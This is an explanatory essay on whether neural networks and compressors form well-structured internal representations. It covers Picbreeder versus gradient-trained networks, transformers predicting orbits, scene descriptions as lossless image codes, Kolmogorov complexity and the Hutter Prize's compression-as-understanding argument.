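If different internals can produce the same behaviour, a network might behave well despite poor internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Each neuron's activity across all the pixels therefore also forms a picture, so a person can see everything the network computes.

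The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. An evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind the chosen pictures to make the next generation. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same layers, starting from random weights, by the standard method of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The two networks produced practically identical images of a skull.

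The two networks differed greatly in their internal structure. The evolved network had only 24 distinct neuron patterns. Left-right symmetry appeared in its early layers and persisted, and some neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes or the mouth. The trained network's patterns were irregular and had no symmetry before the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or close an eye, whereas in the trained network it distorted the whole skull.

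Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is "fractured" because the network encodes one regularity, such as symmetry, several times in separate pieces, and "entangled" because things that should vary independently affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network has an order that is spread across many neurons, which looking at them one by one would miss. They recombined the neurons' activity with a standard statistical method and changed many weights together in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still produced meaningful variations.

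Fractured internals can cause trouble later, even when a network's present output is perfect. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) trained networks further on one part of a picture, alternating between the original and a variation, and checked the rest of the picture for damage. There was substantially less damage in evolved networks than in conventionally trained ones, as long as the variation suited the way the network had divided up the picture.

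The main reply, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026), concerns what causes the fracture. When Do and colleagues kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained the remaining weights by gradient descent, some neurons became symmetric. They also started from a dense trained network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, which reduced it from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its patterns more orderly.

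Do and colleagues scored each network by the share of its weights that could change slightly while a vision-language model still recognised the picture. Three standard methods of removing weights scored zero, while their own method scored above zero on every picture. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers and fell with fewer or more. On a picture with several objects, the method found partial object-level structure. Gradient descent can therefore find some order in the right architecture, but they never got it to match the original evolved networks.

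Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried a different remedy in *Are UFOs Real?*, which was to change the training. They added a second network that tries to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity, and penalised the first network when the second failed. With this penalty, a network trained to draw a butterfly developed a more regular internal structure. On an arithmetic task, the penalty also let a transformer generalise to unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual training steps. Together with the work on wiring, this suggests that the fracture comes from particular ways of using gradient descent, which is close to what Kumar and colleagues had proposed.

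Evolving pictures through selection does not guarantee a well-organized network either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but no part of it cleanly controlled the mouth or eyes.

It is unclear how far this applies to large models. A network that draws one skull has little reason to encode symmetry only once, because it never has to draw another face. Kumar and colleagues point to GPT-3, an older language model that added up pencils correctly but made mistakes with chickens, and they accept that such errors become less common in larger models. They argue that the representation could still be fractured, as it is in the network that draws the skull perfectly. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) cites their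 work as a challenge to the idea that different networks converge on similar representations.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a much larger network on planetary motion, where the underlying laws are known. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for unseen solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine all later motion, and Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network had learned to rely on this state.

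The researchers gave the trained network small new tasks whose answers depended only on the true state, trained it a little further on each, and examined how it extended the answers to new cases. They chose this method over an ordinary probe because several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activity, and a probe can't show which one the network uses. A network that relied on the state should treat similar states alike and different states differently, but this one often did the reverse.

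They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true state led to the correct law every time.

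The force test may be somewhat unfair, because a small planet's mass, m₁, hardly affects its orbit and so would have been hard for the network to learn from positions. But a network that used Newton's law would still have predicted a force that weakens with distance.

Results for the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead keep roughly what is sufficient, in Soatto and Chiuso's terms, for their training task and lose other information. Models trained to predict moves chose legal ones about 90% of the time or more. When Vafa and colleagues trained one further to output the whole board, the board was often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

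Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of avoidable design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, initially random. The lists therefore held no information at the start about which bins were close together. After training, a weighted sum of these numbers recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, which makes distances unreliable and forces even more so.

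Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates directly and added noise to past positions during training, so that it learned to tolerate its own small errors. They also varied how many past positions it could see, then used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity:

| Past positions visible | R² for the shape of the elliptical orbit | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
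| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

When the network had 100 of the planet's positions, it encoded the orbit's ellipse, which is how Johannes Kepler had described orbits before Newton, but when it had only two, it encoded the force. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and velocity, but they are too few to trace an ellipse.

The reply shows that the original failure was not inevitable, but it doesn't refute Vafa and colleagues' broader point. Liu and colleagues used simpler data, with one planet and a sun of fixed strength. They also relied on readouts, which show that the force is present in the network but not that the network would apply Newton's law to a new task. An intervention would be stronger evidence. A summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes one in a transformer trained on a harmonic oscillator, such as a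 weight on a spring. When researchers edited the internal quantity that a known formula uses, the transformer's predictions changed as the formula implies.

Seeing only two positions also made the orbit network's forecasts worse. An ellipse fitted to 100 points is less affected by noise than a force calculated from two, so the network that saw 100 positions predicted future ones more accurately. Selecting by prediction error alone would therefore favor the Keplerian network, which is a problem for the claim that better prediction, and so better compression, means deeper understanding.

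## A scene description as a lossless code for images

The search for the right scene format and the search for shorter codes meet in inverse graphics. A description recovered from a photograph never redraws it perfectly, so Burfoot (2011), in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, adds a correction to the rendered picture:

$$I = G(D) + R$$

Here I is the photograph, D is the description, G(D) is the picture the graphics program draws from D, and R is the residual. Anyone with the same graphics program can rebuild every pixel from D and R, so together they are a lossless code for the photograph.

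By itself the equation permits absurd descriptions. Burfoot points out that a language with coloured spheres in it can reproduce any picture by placing one tiny sphere at each pixel. The residual vanishes, but the photographed room would need 65,536 spheres, and listing their colours and positions would take more bits than the raw file. What has to be short is the sum

$$L(D) + L(I \mid D)$$

where L(D) is the length of the description and L(I | D) is the number of bits that the exact image still costs once the receiver has the description. This is a two-part code. Choosing the description with the smallest sum is an application of minimum description length, a principle that the information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed for fitting statistical models.

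Bayesian inference leads to the same rule. With ideal code lengths of −log₂ p, the sum equals −log₂ [p(D) p(I | D)]. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a description in the light of the image:

$$p(D \mid I)=\frac{p(D)\,p(I \mid D)}{p(I)}$$

Since p(I) is the same for every description, the description with the shortest total code length is also the most probable given the image. Suppose that a cat on the sofa has a prior probability of 1/1,024. Mentioning the cat adds 10 bits to the description, so it shortens the total only if it makes the photograph more than 1,024 times as probable. Burfoot would choose the prior probabilities and description language that give the shortest total over a large collection of images. He notes that a crude language may give a shorter total than a realistic one if programs can find good descriptions in it more easily.

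A description is unlikely to shorten the total code length much by luck. If the old predictor's probabilities were correct, a rival code fixed in advance would save k or more bits with a probability of at most 2^(−k). To save k bits on an image, the rival must assign it at least 2^k times the old probability, and the rival's probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The chance of saving 20 bits is therefore less than one in a million. A description that saves more than a few bits has almost certainly captured some regularity that the old predictor missed, but that regularity may not be the one the description's label suggests. A row for "armchair" could help only because it raises the predicted probability of brown pixels in one corner.

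### What a list of ten objects saves

Suppose that a generic predictor, which uses only neighbouring pixels, needs 3 bits to encode each of the photograph's 196,608 colour values. Suppose also that giving the predictor the 1,540-bit object list from the first section, which contains the approximate positions of the sofa, the lamp and the rug, reduces this to 2.9 bits per value.

| Code | Description | Image given description | Total |
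|---|---|---|---|
| Generic predictor | 0 | 589,824 | 589,824 |
| With object list | 1,540 | 570,163 | 571,703 |

The list shortens the code for the pixels by 19,661 bits, about thirteen times its own length. An improvement of only 0.008 bits per value would be enough to offset the bits the list adds. The list makes up less than 0.3% of the code, but the whole file shrinks by just 3%.

The budget also shows how precise the list should be. Adding one bit to each of its 90 position, rotation and size numbers lengthens the list by 90 bits, so the extra precision is worthwhile only if it saves more than 90 bits on the pixels. If 7 bits per number were enough instead of 16, the list would shrink to 730 bits.

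Now suppose the camera stays still and films the room for a minute at 30 frames a second. One list serves all 1,800 frames, so it adds less than one bit per frame. Compared with the generic predictor, it saves about 35 million bits, roughly 23,000 times the number needed to encode the list.

However, a much simpler predictor, which copies the previous frame, does better. Suppose that each colour value contains random sensor noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level. Encoding bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ takes about log₂(4.13σ) bits per value, or 2.05 bits here, and no knowledge of the room can reduce that. The copying predictor needs about half a bit more, because the copied value is also noisy. At 2.55 bits per value, it saves 159 million bits over the minute without representing any objects. Averaging many earlier frames removes most of the extra half bit, which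 amounts to about 98,000 bits per frame. After the first frame, the list adds almost no information, because the earlier frames already show where everything is.

A scene description helps compress long, varied video far more than a single photograph, because it can be reused when the view changes. If someone pushes an armchair across the room, a decoder can predict where most of its pixels will go from six new pose numbers (96 bits), although ordinary video formats get much of this benefit by copying shifted blocks of pixels. The difference is larger when the camera turns away from the sofa and comes back a minute later. A predictor that uses only the last frame then needs the whole sofa encoded again, while one that keeps a lasting record of the room does not.

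### Why people see a cube in twelve lines

Thomas Marill, a researcher at MIT, used code lengths to explain why people see three-dimensional objects in flat line drawings. For example, twelve lines on paper can look like a wire cube, even though people could see them as just a flat pattern. In *Why Do We See Three-Dimensional Objects?*, Marill (1992) proposed that people see the object because it is simpler than the drawing. He thought the most likely reason for this preference was that a mind that remembers much of what it sees benefits from storing it in a compact form.

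His code stores the distance between every pair of corners. A cube has eight corners and therefore 28 distances, but these take only three values: the edge, the diagonal of a face and the diagonal through the middle. The code lists the three values once and then refers to them by number. In the flat drawing, which shows the cube tilted and without perspective, the distances between the same 28 pairs take thirteen values. The code is 245 bits long for the cube and 560 bits long for the drawing.

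The object was also simpler than its drawing in Marill's other twelve examples, which included a staircase, a pyramid and a patch of a sphere. The saving depends on how regular the object is, and was 56% for the cube but only 10% for a deliberately asymmetric object (924 bits against 1,027 for its drawing).

That leaves the question of why people see a cube and not one of the infinitely many other wire objects that would produce the same drawing. Marill stretched or squashed each object in depth, which leaves the drawing unchanged, and measured the code again:

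| Depth multiplied by | Bits for the cube |
|---|---|
| 0 (the flat drawing) | 560 |
| 0.25 | 553 |
| 0.75 | 545 |
| 1 (the true cube) | 245 |
| 1.5 | 557 |
| 5 | 627 |

In all thirteen cases, the undistorted object had the shortest code. A jagged object that also projects to the cube's drawing took 825 bits to encode.

The evidence is suggestive but narrow. Marill chose the drawings himself, tried only a few distortions and mostly assumed what viewers see. He admitted that a different coding scheme would give different numbers. His code leaves out the object's orientation, so the cube's 245 bits are not enough to redraw the picture. A solid figure needs two more angles than a flat one to fix its pose. At 16 bits each, these would bring the cube to 277 bits, still about half the drawing's 560.

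### Compression as a way to do vision research

Burfoot wanted to run the whole of computer vision on this principle. He set out his Compression Rate Method in online posts in 2010 and in the draft book a year later. Researchers first collect a large database T, such as millions of photographs. Anyone with a theory f about the data writes it as a lossless compression program, and its score is

$$L(T \mid f) + H(f)$$

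where L(T | f) is the length of the compressed database and H(f) the length of the program. The theory with the lowest total is the champion until somebody beats it. Burfoot argued that such a contest would make researchers discover what images are really like, a claim that he extended to understanding in general.

He explains the second term with a story about a physicist who uses a very short program to compress a dead colleague's measurements from 870 billion bits to 3.3 billion. A rival team gets the file down to 2.1 billion bits, but the physicist finds that their program takes up another 6.7 billion, which brings their score to 8.8 billion.

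The object list also needs a renderer and a catalogue of classes, and their size must be counted. If they took 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits, a saving of 18,121 bits per photograph would offset them after about 4,400 photographs. The method therefore needs large databases.

Burfoot's main example is a camera beside a highway. Since the background hardly changes, most of the new information comes from passing cars. A first compressor could find each moving patch of pixels and use its speed to predict where it will be in the next frame. A better one could include a small graphics program for drawing wheels, which are dark rings with pale centres, and send only each wheel's size and position. Later versions could use the fact that most cars are painted one colour, and eventually send the make and model instead of describing the shape. If a car doesn't fit these patterns, the compressor can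 still encode it as a moving patch of pixels.

He also shows that several standard vision tasks are compression tasks in disguise. The clearest case is stereo matching, where he credits the argument to the mathematician David Mumford. Two eyes or cameras side by side receive nearly the same picture, but near objects shift more between the two than far ones. If I_L and I_R are the left and right pictures, the shift d(x, y), called the disparity, satisfies

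$$I_R(x,y) \approx I_L\big(x+d(x,y),\,y\big)$$

An encoder can send the left picture, the disparities and a residual for the right picture instead of sending both pictures in full. If a raw pixel takes 8 bits, a disparity 1 bit and a residual 4 bits, this saves 3 bits for every pixel in the right picture, though the gain over a good generic predictor would be smaller. The disparities vary smoothly across a surface and jump at its edges. An encoder that exploits both facts has in effect found depth and then separate objects, without either concept being built in.

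The method would also test scene formats. Burfoot imagines an ancient Greek with a modern computer who trains a program to label photographs by their share of earth, air, fire and water. If his fellow philosophers mostly agree on the labels, the program will learn to reproduce them and score well, and the test will not reveal that the four elements do not exist. Including the labels in a compressed code for the photographs would show whether they help to predict the pixels. Burfoot makes the same criticism of research on dividing images into regions, including one method that chose regions by minimising a code length but whose compression performance was never reported.

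Sceptics objected from the start that pixel noise would swamp any savings from knowing about cars. Part of this objection is easy to answer, because noise that nobody can predict adds about the same number of bits to every competitor's score and so does not change who wins. In the illustrative photograph, noise accounts for 2.05 of the generic predictor's 3 bits. The list removes about a tenth of the remaining 0.95, which is a respectable share even though it looks tiny next to the whole file.

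The objection is stronger as a prediction about how researchers would behave. A slightly better sensor model that saved 0.1 bits per value would save as much as the entire object list, and its designers would have learned about cameras instead of furniture. McCluskey's *Book review* (2016) of the draft raises a similar worry about company data. He expected automatic compression to produce a few valuable groupings and a lot of nearly useless knowledge, such as the similarity between two large banks. He also thought lossy compression was a more natural goal, since brains and scientific theories both discard detail, but he realised that a good lossy code becomes lossless when the encoder adds the corrections. Whether those corrections have anything to do with understanding is a separate dispute.

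### How well current systems recover scene programs

Burfoot's scheme needs programs that can find good descriptions, and few existed in 2011. Researchers had mostly worked on parts of the problem, such as inferring shape from shading, which He and colleagues date to 1970. Neural scene representations later reproduced scenes very well, but He and colleagues note that they did not yield an editable program.

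In *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning*, Yin, Ge and colleagues (2026) observe that vision-language models lack the fine spatial sense to write a scene program in one attempt. Their system, VIGA, therefore writes code, renders it, compares the result with the photograph and edits the code.

The broadest test so far, *4DCodeBench* (Shen, Kovačič and colleagues, 2026), gave 18 models 200 short videos of moving scenes, such as colliding blocks, cloth and pouring liquids. Each model had to write a program that, without access to the video, rebuilds the scene and its motion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 0.91 for appearance and static geometry and 0.67 for motion. Every model scored lower on motion on average. People who compared the results side by side ranked the models in almost the same order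 as the automatic scores did.

About two-thirds of the programs moved objects along paths given by formulas, and 19% contained a custom physics simulation. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a prescribed path can score well. Like the network that encoded Kepler's ellipses, a program that prescribes a path can match the observed motion without containing the law that produces it. It would probably get the motion wrong if someone pushed the block harder.

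Some programs get even the static scene right from only one side. *BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets 223 tasks in Blender, 145 of them with pictures or videos as references. GPT-6 Astra scored 79.9 out of 100 and met every requirement on 42.2% of tasks. In one of its failures, two people inspecting a soybean field looked fine from the submitted camera but vanished from the side. This error would not lengthen a code for one photograph. A flat cut-out of a person may even take fewer bits to describe than a solid body. The solid body saves bits overall only when the code must also reproduce a second view. *BVB* (2026) uses a test that is harder to pass with cut-outs. Models rebuild 288 real indoor scenes from video, and 5,130 questions then test the finished Blender files.

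*SceneRig* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about the residual. Its system turns one photograph of a tabletop into an editable scene and tests its adjustments in a physics simulator. The paper compares it with VIGA, REST3D, SceneConductor and SimFoundry, all using the same language model, Claude Opus 5. In the table, the match to the photograph is averaged over 80 images, and the other columns cover 44 simulated scenes with known object positions. The placement score is 1 if a system finds every object, adds no extra ones and puts each within 10 centimetres of its true position.

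| System | Match to photograph (PSNR, decibels) | Placement score | Average error in object count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SceneConductor | 10.1 | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| REST3D | 11.1 | 0.29 | 3.20 |
| VIGA | 11.4 | 0.29 | 3.36 |
| SimFoundry | 12.1 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| SceneRig | 13.3 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

SceneRig recovers a nearly correct object list, but its renderings are still far from the photographs. Their score of 13.3 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 55 brightness levels out of 255. An encoder that subtracted the rendering from the photograph and coded each difference separately could need up to 7.8 bits per colour value, compared with 8 for the raw image and 3 for the generic predictor. A practical compressor would have to predict each value from neighbouring pixels as well as the rendering.

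The reconstructions were still useful. When Luo and colleagues replayed 25 recorded robot movements in the rebuilt scenes, 20 succeeded with SceneRig and 9 with SimFoundry. In one of SimFoundry's scenes, an apple and its plate formed a single mesh, so the simulated robot lifted both. A fused apple and plate look the same as separate ones in a still photograph, so compressing that photograph does not favor the correct version. Compressing a video of someone taking the apple would. Even SceneRig has trouble with whole rooms, where furniture hides other furniture and many objects touch, so the photographed room would be harder to reconstruct than any of these tabletops.

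Shen and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues judged scenes by features such as appearance, geometry and motion. Their results show that machines can now write fairly good scene descriptions. But they did not judge scenes by the number of bits in the programs and residuals, so their results don't show whether those descriptions would shorten a lossless code.

### Whether the shortest program is the canonical representation

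If shorter codes are better, the best possible description might seem to be the shortest program that prints the photograph exactly. Its length is the photograph's Kolmogorov complexity. For a computer U, which takes a program p and produces an output, the complexity of a string x is

$$K_U(x)=\min\{\,|p| : U(p)=x\,\}$$

where |p| is the program's length in bits. Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov arrived at this idea separately in the 1960s. It no longer requires anyone to choose a format, because meshes, object lists, radiance fields and neural networks are all programs and can all compete.

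The definition does depend on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. If U is universal, meaning that it can simulate any other computer, then for every other computer V there is a constant c such that, for all strings x,

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c$$

The proof is to put a simulator of V in front of the shortest program that prints x on V. The combined program prints x on U, and c is the length of the simulator, which does not depend on x. Burfoot gives the example of a self-taught programmer who beats the record in a language he invented, and who can satisfy his rivals by adding a simulator to his entry.

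The constant hardly matters for a very large database, but it can exceed the size of a single picture. A one-megabyte simulator takes 8 million bits, about five times as many as the raw photograph, so two researchers using different languages could disagree completely about which description of the room is shortest. For the minute of video, the same constant is only about 0.3% of the 2.8 billion bits in the raw form. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the shortest programs in the two languages have similar lengths, not that they describe the room in similar ways.

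No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose one could. With a few extra lines, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. The whole program might be only a few million bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction. Running all the shorter programs to see which ones print a given string does not work either, because some of them run forever and no general test can identify all of those. Any working compressor gives an upper limit on the complexity, and Burfoot describes his method as a search for ever lower limits, though in general researchers could not know when they had reached the minimum.

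There may also be more than one shortest program. A rule could select the first in alphabetical order, but that would be a convention within one language, like choosing the smallest of the equivalent rotation angles for a square table.

The shortest program also doesn't have to be readable. Its bits will look almost random, because any substantial repetition could be used to make it shorter. A readable object list wastes almost 22 bits on the order of its ten rows, which can come in 3,628,800 orders that all describe the same room. An ideal code would avoid this waste, perhaps by fixing the order with a rule or by using it to store 21 bits of the rug's pattern. If the order stored part of the pattern, the list would still name the sofa and the lamp, but the description and the residual would no longer be separate. The shortest program may also run far too slowly for a robot that has to avoid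 the table.

A short code does not even need to settle on one description. Instead of choosing a single D, a predictor can add up the probabilities that all possible descriptions give to the image:

$$P(I)=\sum_{D} p(D)\,p(I \mid D)$$

This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so the code is never longer than the best two-part code built from the same probabilities. When the ten rows may come in any order, the code saves the 22 bits wasted on specifying that order. If a photograph leaves it unclear whether a cushion is loose, the predictor can keep both possibilities. A network that assigns good probabilities to pixels could therefore compress at least as well as any system with an explicit object list, without producing such a list.

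## The argument from lossless compression to understanding and general intelligence

Some researchers treat a network's code length as a measure of how much it understands, even if it compresses photographs of rooms well without producing a list of the furniture. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin declared that "comprehension is compression", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next word well requires understanding the reality behind the text. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) recounts his example of a program that has to predict how a detective story ends. Guessing "the butler" every time will not work, because the answer depends on the facts, lies and motives in each story.

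The argument has four premises:

1. A system that compresses data better also predicts them better.
2. Once a system has used up the easy regularities, it can compress further only by modelling whatever produced the data.
3. Modelling what produced the data amounts to understanding it.
4. Doing this for broad enough data, such as an encyclopedia, requires general intelligence.

If all four are true, a system that came close to the best possible compression of such data would be generally intelligent. People often draw the stronger conclusion that, of any two systems, the one with the shorter code is more capable.

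Premise 1 is a theorem as long as it concerns the data being compressed, because code length measures how well that data is predicted. Extending it to later data requires further assumptions, such as that the same process will continue to generate the data. Premises 2 and 4 are conjectures that experiments could support or undermine. Premise 3 depends on what "understanding" means, so experiments alone cannot settle it.

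### Prediction from all possible programs

The theoretical support for the argument starts with Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. For a universal computer U, it assigns data that begin with the string x the probability

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots}2^{-|p|}$$

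The sum covers all programs p whose output begins with x. A program 10 bits longer than another counts 1/1,024 as much. To predict the next bit, one compares M for x followed by 0 with M for x followed by 1.

This predictor makes few mistakes on any sequence that a short program can produce. If a 5,000-bit program prints the sequence, M assigns every opening stretch of it a probability of at least 2^(−5,000), so the total code length never exceeds 5,000 bits, even for a trillion digits. Each time the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, it adds at least one bit to the code length, so this can happen at most 5,000 times. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (Franz, 2015) states that the probability M assigns to the correct next symbol approaches 1.

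The digits of π, for example, look random to anyone who does not recognise them, yet a short program can print as many as one likes. But Franz points out that the first few digits may not contain enough information to identify π, which people discovered through geometry. The theorem allows for this, since the predictor may use its 5,000 bits on early mistakes. The theorem also assumes unlimited computing time. No program can calculate M exactly, so real systems can only approximate the ideal that the theorem describes.

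### Text compression as a test of intelligence

Matt Mahoney, who wrote an influential family of compression programs called PAQ, proposed compression as a practical test. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argues that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging written messages. The connection is conditional probability. A model that knew how probable every conversation was could work out how probable each answer was after a given question:

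$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})=\frac{P(\text{question, answer})}{P(\text{question})}$$

An ideal model of human writing would reply as people do if it chose answers with these probabilities, but it would also reproduce human errors. If 60% of writers give the wrong date for a battle, the best code for their writing assigns the wrong date a probability of 0.6. This is because people produced the text, and they are only partly guided by the facts they write about.

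In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter began paying prizes for progress on such a test. Since 2020 the task has been to compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia. Hutter Prize entries are measured by the combined size of the compressor and a self-extracting archive, which must reproduce the file exactly without outside data. The programs can use up to 10 gigabytes of memory but no graphics processor, and each must finish in about 50 hours on the organisers' test machine. An entry must beat the record by at least 1%, and wins a share of €500,000 equal to its percentage improvement.

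According to the Hutter Prize's page *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record is 110,793,128 bytes. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix, which improved on the previous record by 1.59% and earned them €7,950. The best result before the prize moved to the larger file was 116,673,681 bytes, so five years of work reduced the total by about 5%.

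The contest is lossless partly because a lossy contest would need someone to decide in advance which details a program may drop. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a list of questions and answers, gives typing errors as an example. People who type y for z may be using another country's keyboard, so the errors in an article may be related to its subject. A program that corrected them would lose a little information about who wrote what.

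The organisers count the decompressor's size because the decompressor could otherwise store the data itself. If only the archive counted, a one-gigabyte program that prints enwik9 from an empty archive would score zero. Under the rules it scores one gigabyte, the same as no compression. Testing models on held-out data is a common alternative, but according to the Hutter Prize page, this fails when the training data contain copies of the test data, as they easily can when both come from the internet.

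Counting the decompressor's size seems to rule out large neural networks. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model that is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text would need about 800 terabytes of text to break even. On a single gigabyte, a very capable language model would score worse than a zip program. The essay concludes that counting the decompressor prevents cheating but has also cut the prize off from modern AI. It proposes asking systems to predict future edits to Wikipedia, which nobody can have memorised.

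Sequential, or prequential, coding avoids the size penalty. The compressor and the decompressor start with the same untrained network. The network predicts the next piece of text, the compressor stores that piece using the prediction, and both copies then train on it. The decompressor can repeat every training step because it has already recovered the same text, so the archive does not need to include the trained weights. Fabrice Bellard's nncp uses this method. One version had 56 million parameters, which at two bytes each would take up 112 megabytes, more than the record entry's total size. Yet nncp's whole decompressor takes up less than one megabyte. Without a graphics processor, nncp is too slow to qualify for the prize.

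Even the prize's own entries use a little training done in advance. *cmix-obias*, a later submission built on fx2-cmix, includes a correction network whose weights take up 23,002 bytes. The network improves the result only if it saves more bytes than it adds.

Hutter chose text because he expected that compressing photos and video would mostly require modelling physics rather than thought. He argues on his page that a program could learn about space from phrases such as "the white house right of the beautiful tree". Burfoot would have had contestants compress pictures directly. Hutter and Burfoot agree on premise 1 but disagree about which data are broad enough for premise 4.

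### Whether the last savings require a model of the source

The prize's questions and answers support premise 2 with a passage about web documents that has 12 words missing. A reader who knows no English could guess "HTML" and "XML" before "documents", because they appear there earlier in the passage. A reader who knows English could also guess "represented" from the grammar and "two" from a list with two items. An expert could also guess "SGML", an older document language. Restoring more of the missing words therefore takes more knowledge.

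This ladder is plausible, but the passage doesn't estimate how many bits each rung saves. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a ranking with looser limits than the prize, provides some evidence. It counts the size of the decompressor but not the compressor, so its figure for fx2-cmix is slightly lower than the official record.

| Program | What its predictions use | Total size of enwik9, megabytes | Bits per byte |
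|---|---|---|---|
| arb255 | Frequencies of single characters | 644.6 | 5.16 |
| Info-ZIP | Repeated strings and common symbols | 322.6 | 2.58 |
| ppmd | Up to ten preceding characters | 184.0 | 1.47 |
| fx2-cmix | A mixture of many models | 110.4 | 0.88 |
| nncp | A transformer that trains as it compresses | 107.3 | 0.86 |

A program that only counts what usually follows the last few characters achieves 91% of nncp's reduction in file size, and Info-ZIP achieves 76%. Any real understanding must therefore show up mainly in the remaining 9%, and much of that may also come from better statistics of the same kind.

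The best scores don't guarantee human-level prediction either. Shannon's experiments with people guessing letters estimated the information in English at roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, and fx2-cmix's score is already within that range. But about a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links and other markup, which can be far more predictable than prose. The people in such experiments also had years of reading experience, which would count as part of their decompressor under the prize's rules.

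In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk about the contest, Fraser (2026) asks whether the winning programs learn syntax, meaning or just formatting, and suspects that recent ones are overfitted to enwik9. The rules explicitly allow tuning to that file. *fx2-cmix* lists language processing among its main changes, but also a new order for the articles and a special transformation of Wikipedia's format.

Counting the program's size limits how much of the compression can be luck. If designers can choose among 2^N settings, recording their choice takes N bits. Those N bits cancel the advantage of having many settings to try, so the probability of saving k further bits by luck is still at most 2^(−k). A large saving beyond the bits needed to record the settings therefore almost certainly reflects a real regularity in the file. However, that regularity may be specific to Wikipedia's layout in 2006 and useless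 for understanding a newspaper.

In a 2015 online discussion, Burfoot wrote that lossless compression implies understanding, whereas lossy compression may or may not. A critic replied that this did not hold until a compressor approached the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, because low-level detail makes up most of an image and a compressor could compress very well by capturing that detail alone. Burfoot conceded that good compression is possible without deep understanding, but answered that deep understanding would ultimately compress better. For example, text compressors that use statistics of word pairs or triples do well, but a sophisticated model of grammar would eventually beat them.

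Suppose a text contains "the armchairs near the lamp are". A model of word pairs, which predicts the next word from "lamp" alone, might give "are" a probability of 0.2 and "is" most of the rest. Encoding "are" would then take 2.3 bits. A model that matches the verb to "armchairs" might give "are" a probability of 0.98, which would reduce this to 0.03 bits. If such a case comes up once in every thousand words, and words take 8 bits on average, matching the verb to its subject makes the compressed file about 0.03% smaller.

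That is enough to decide a contest between two otherwise equal systems, which supports Burfoot's reply. If the systems are unequal, a better list of common names could easily outweigh it. His "eventually" therefore means after simpler improvements have run out, and the critic is right that a system may lead before then because of something much less interesting. The best programs in the table also do not show whether grammar has to be explicit, because a transformer can learn agreement between nouns and verbs without being given grammatical rules.

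Pseudorandom data show a different weakness in premise 2. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a seed, say 256 secret bits, into a gigabyte of digits that no practical test can tell from random ones. The gigabyte has very low Kolmogorov complexity, since the program and the seed reproduce it exactly. Without the seed, an expert who knows every line of the generator can compress the digits no better than a zip program can, because trying 2^256 seeds is infeasible. Someone who finds the seed on a piece of paper can compress them to almost nothing. The difference of nearly a gigabyte in code length comes from having the seed, not from understanding the data better.

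Ordinary photographs and text do not usually contain secrets of this kind, although the same problem arises in video games that use random-number generators to draw rough surfaces. The case still matters for the claim about the limit, because the best possible code may depend on a fact that no feasible amount of intelligence could recover from the data.

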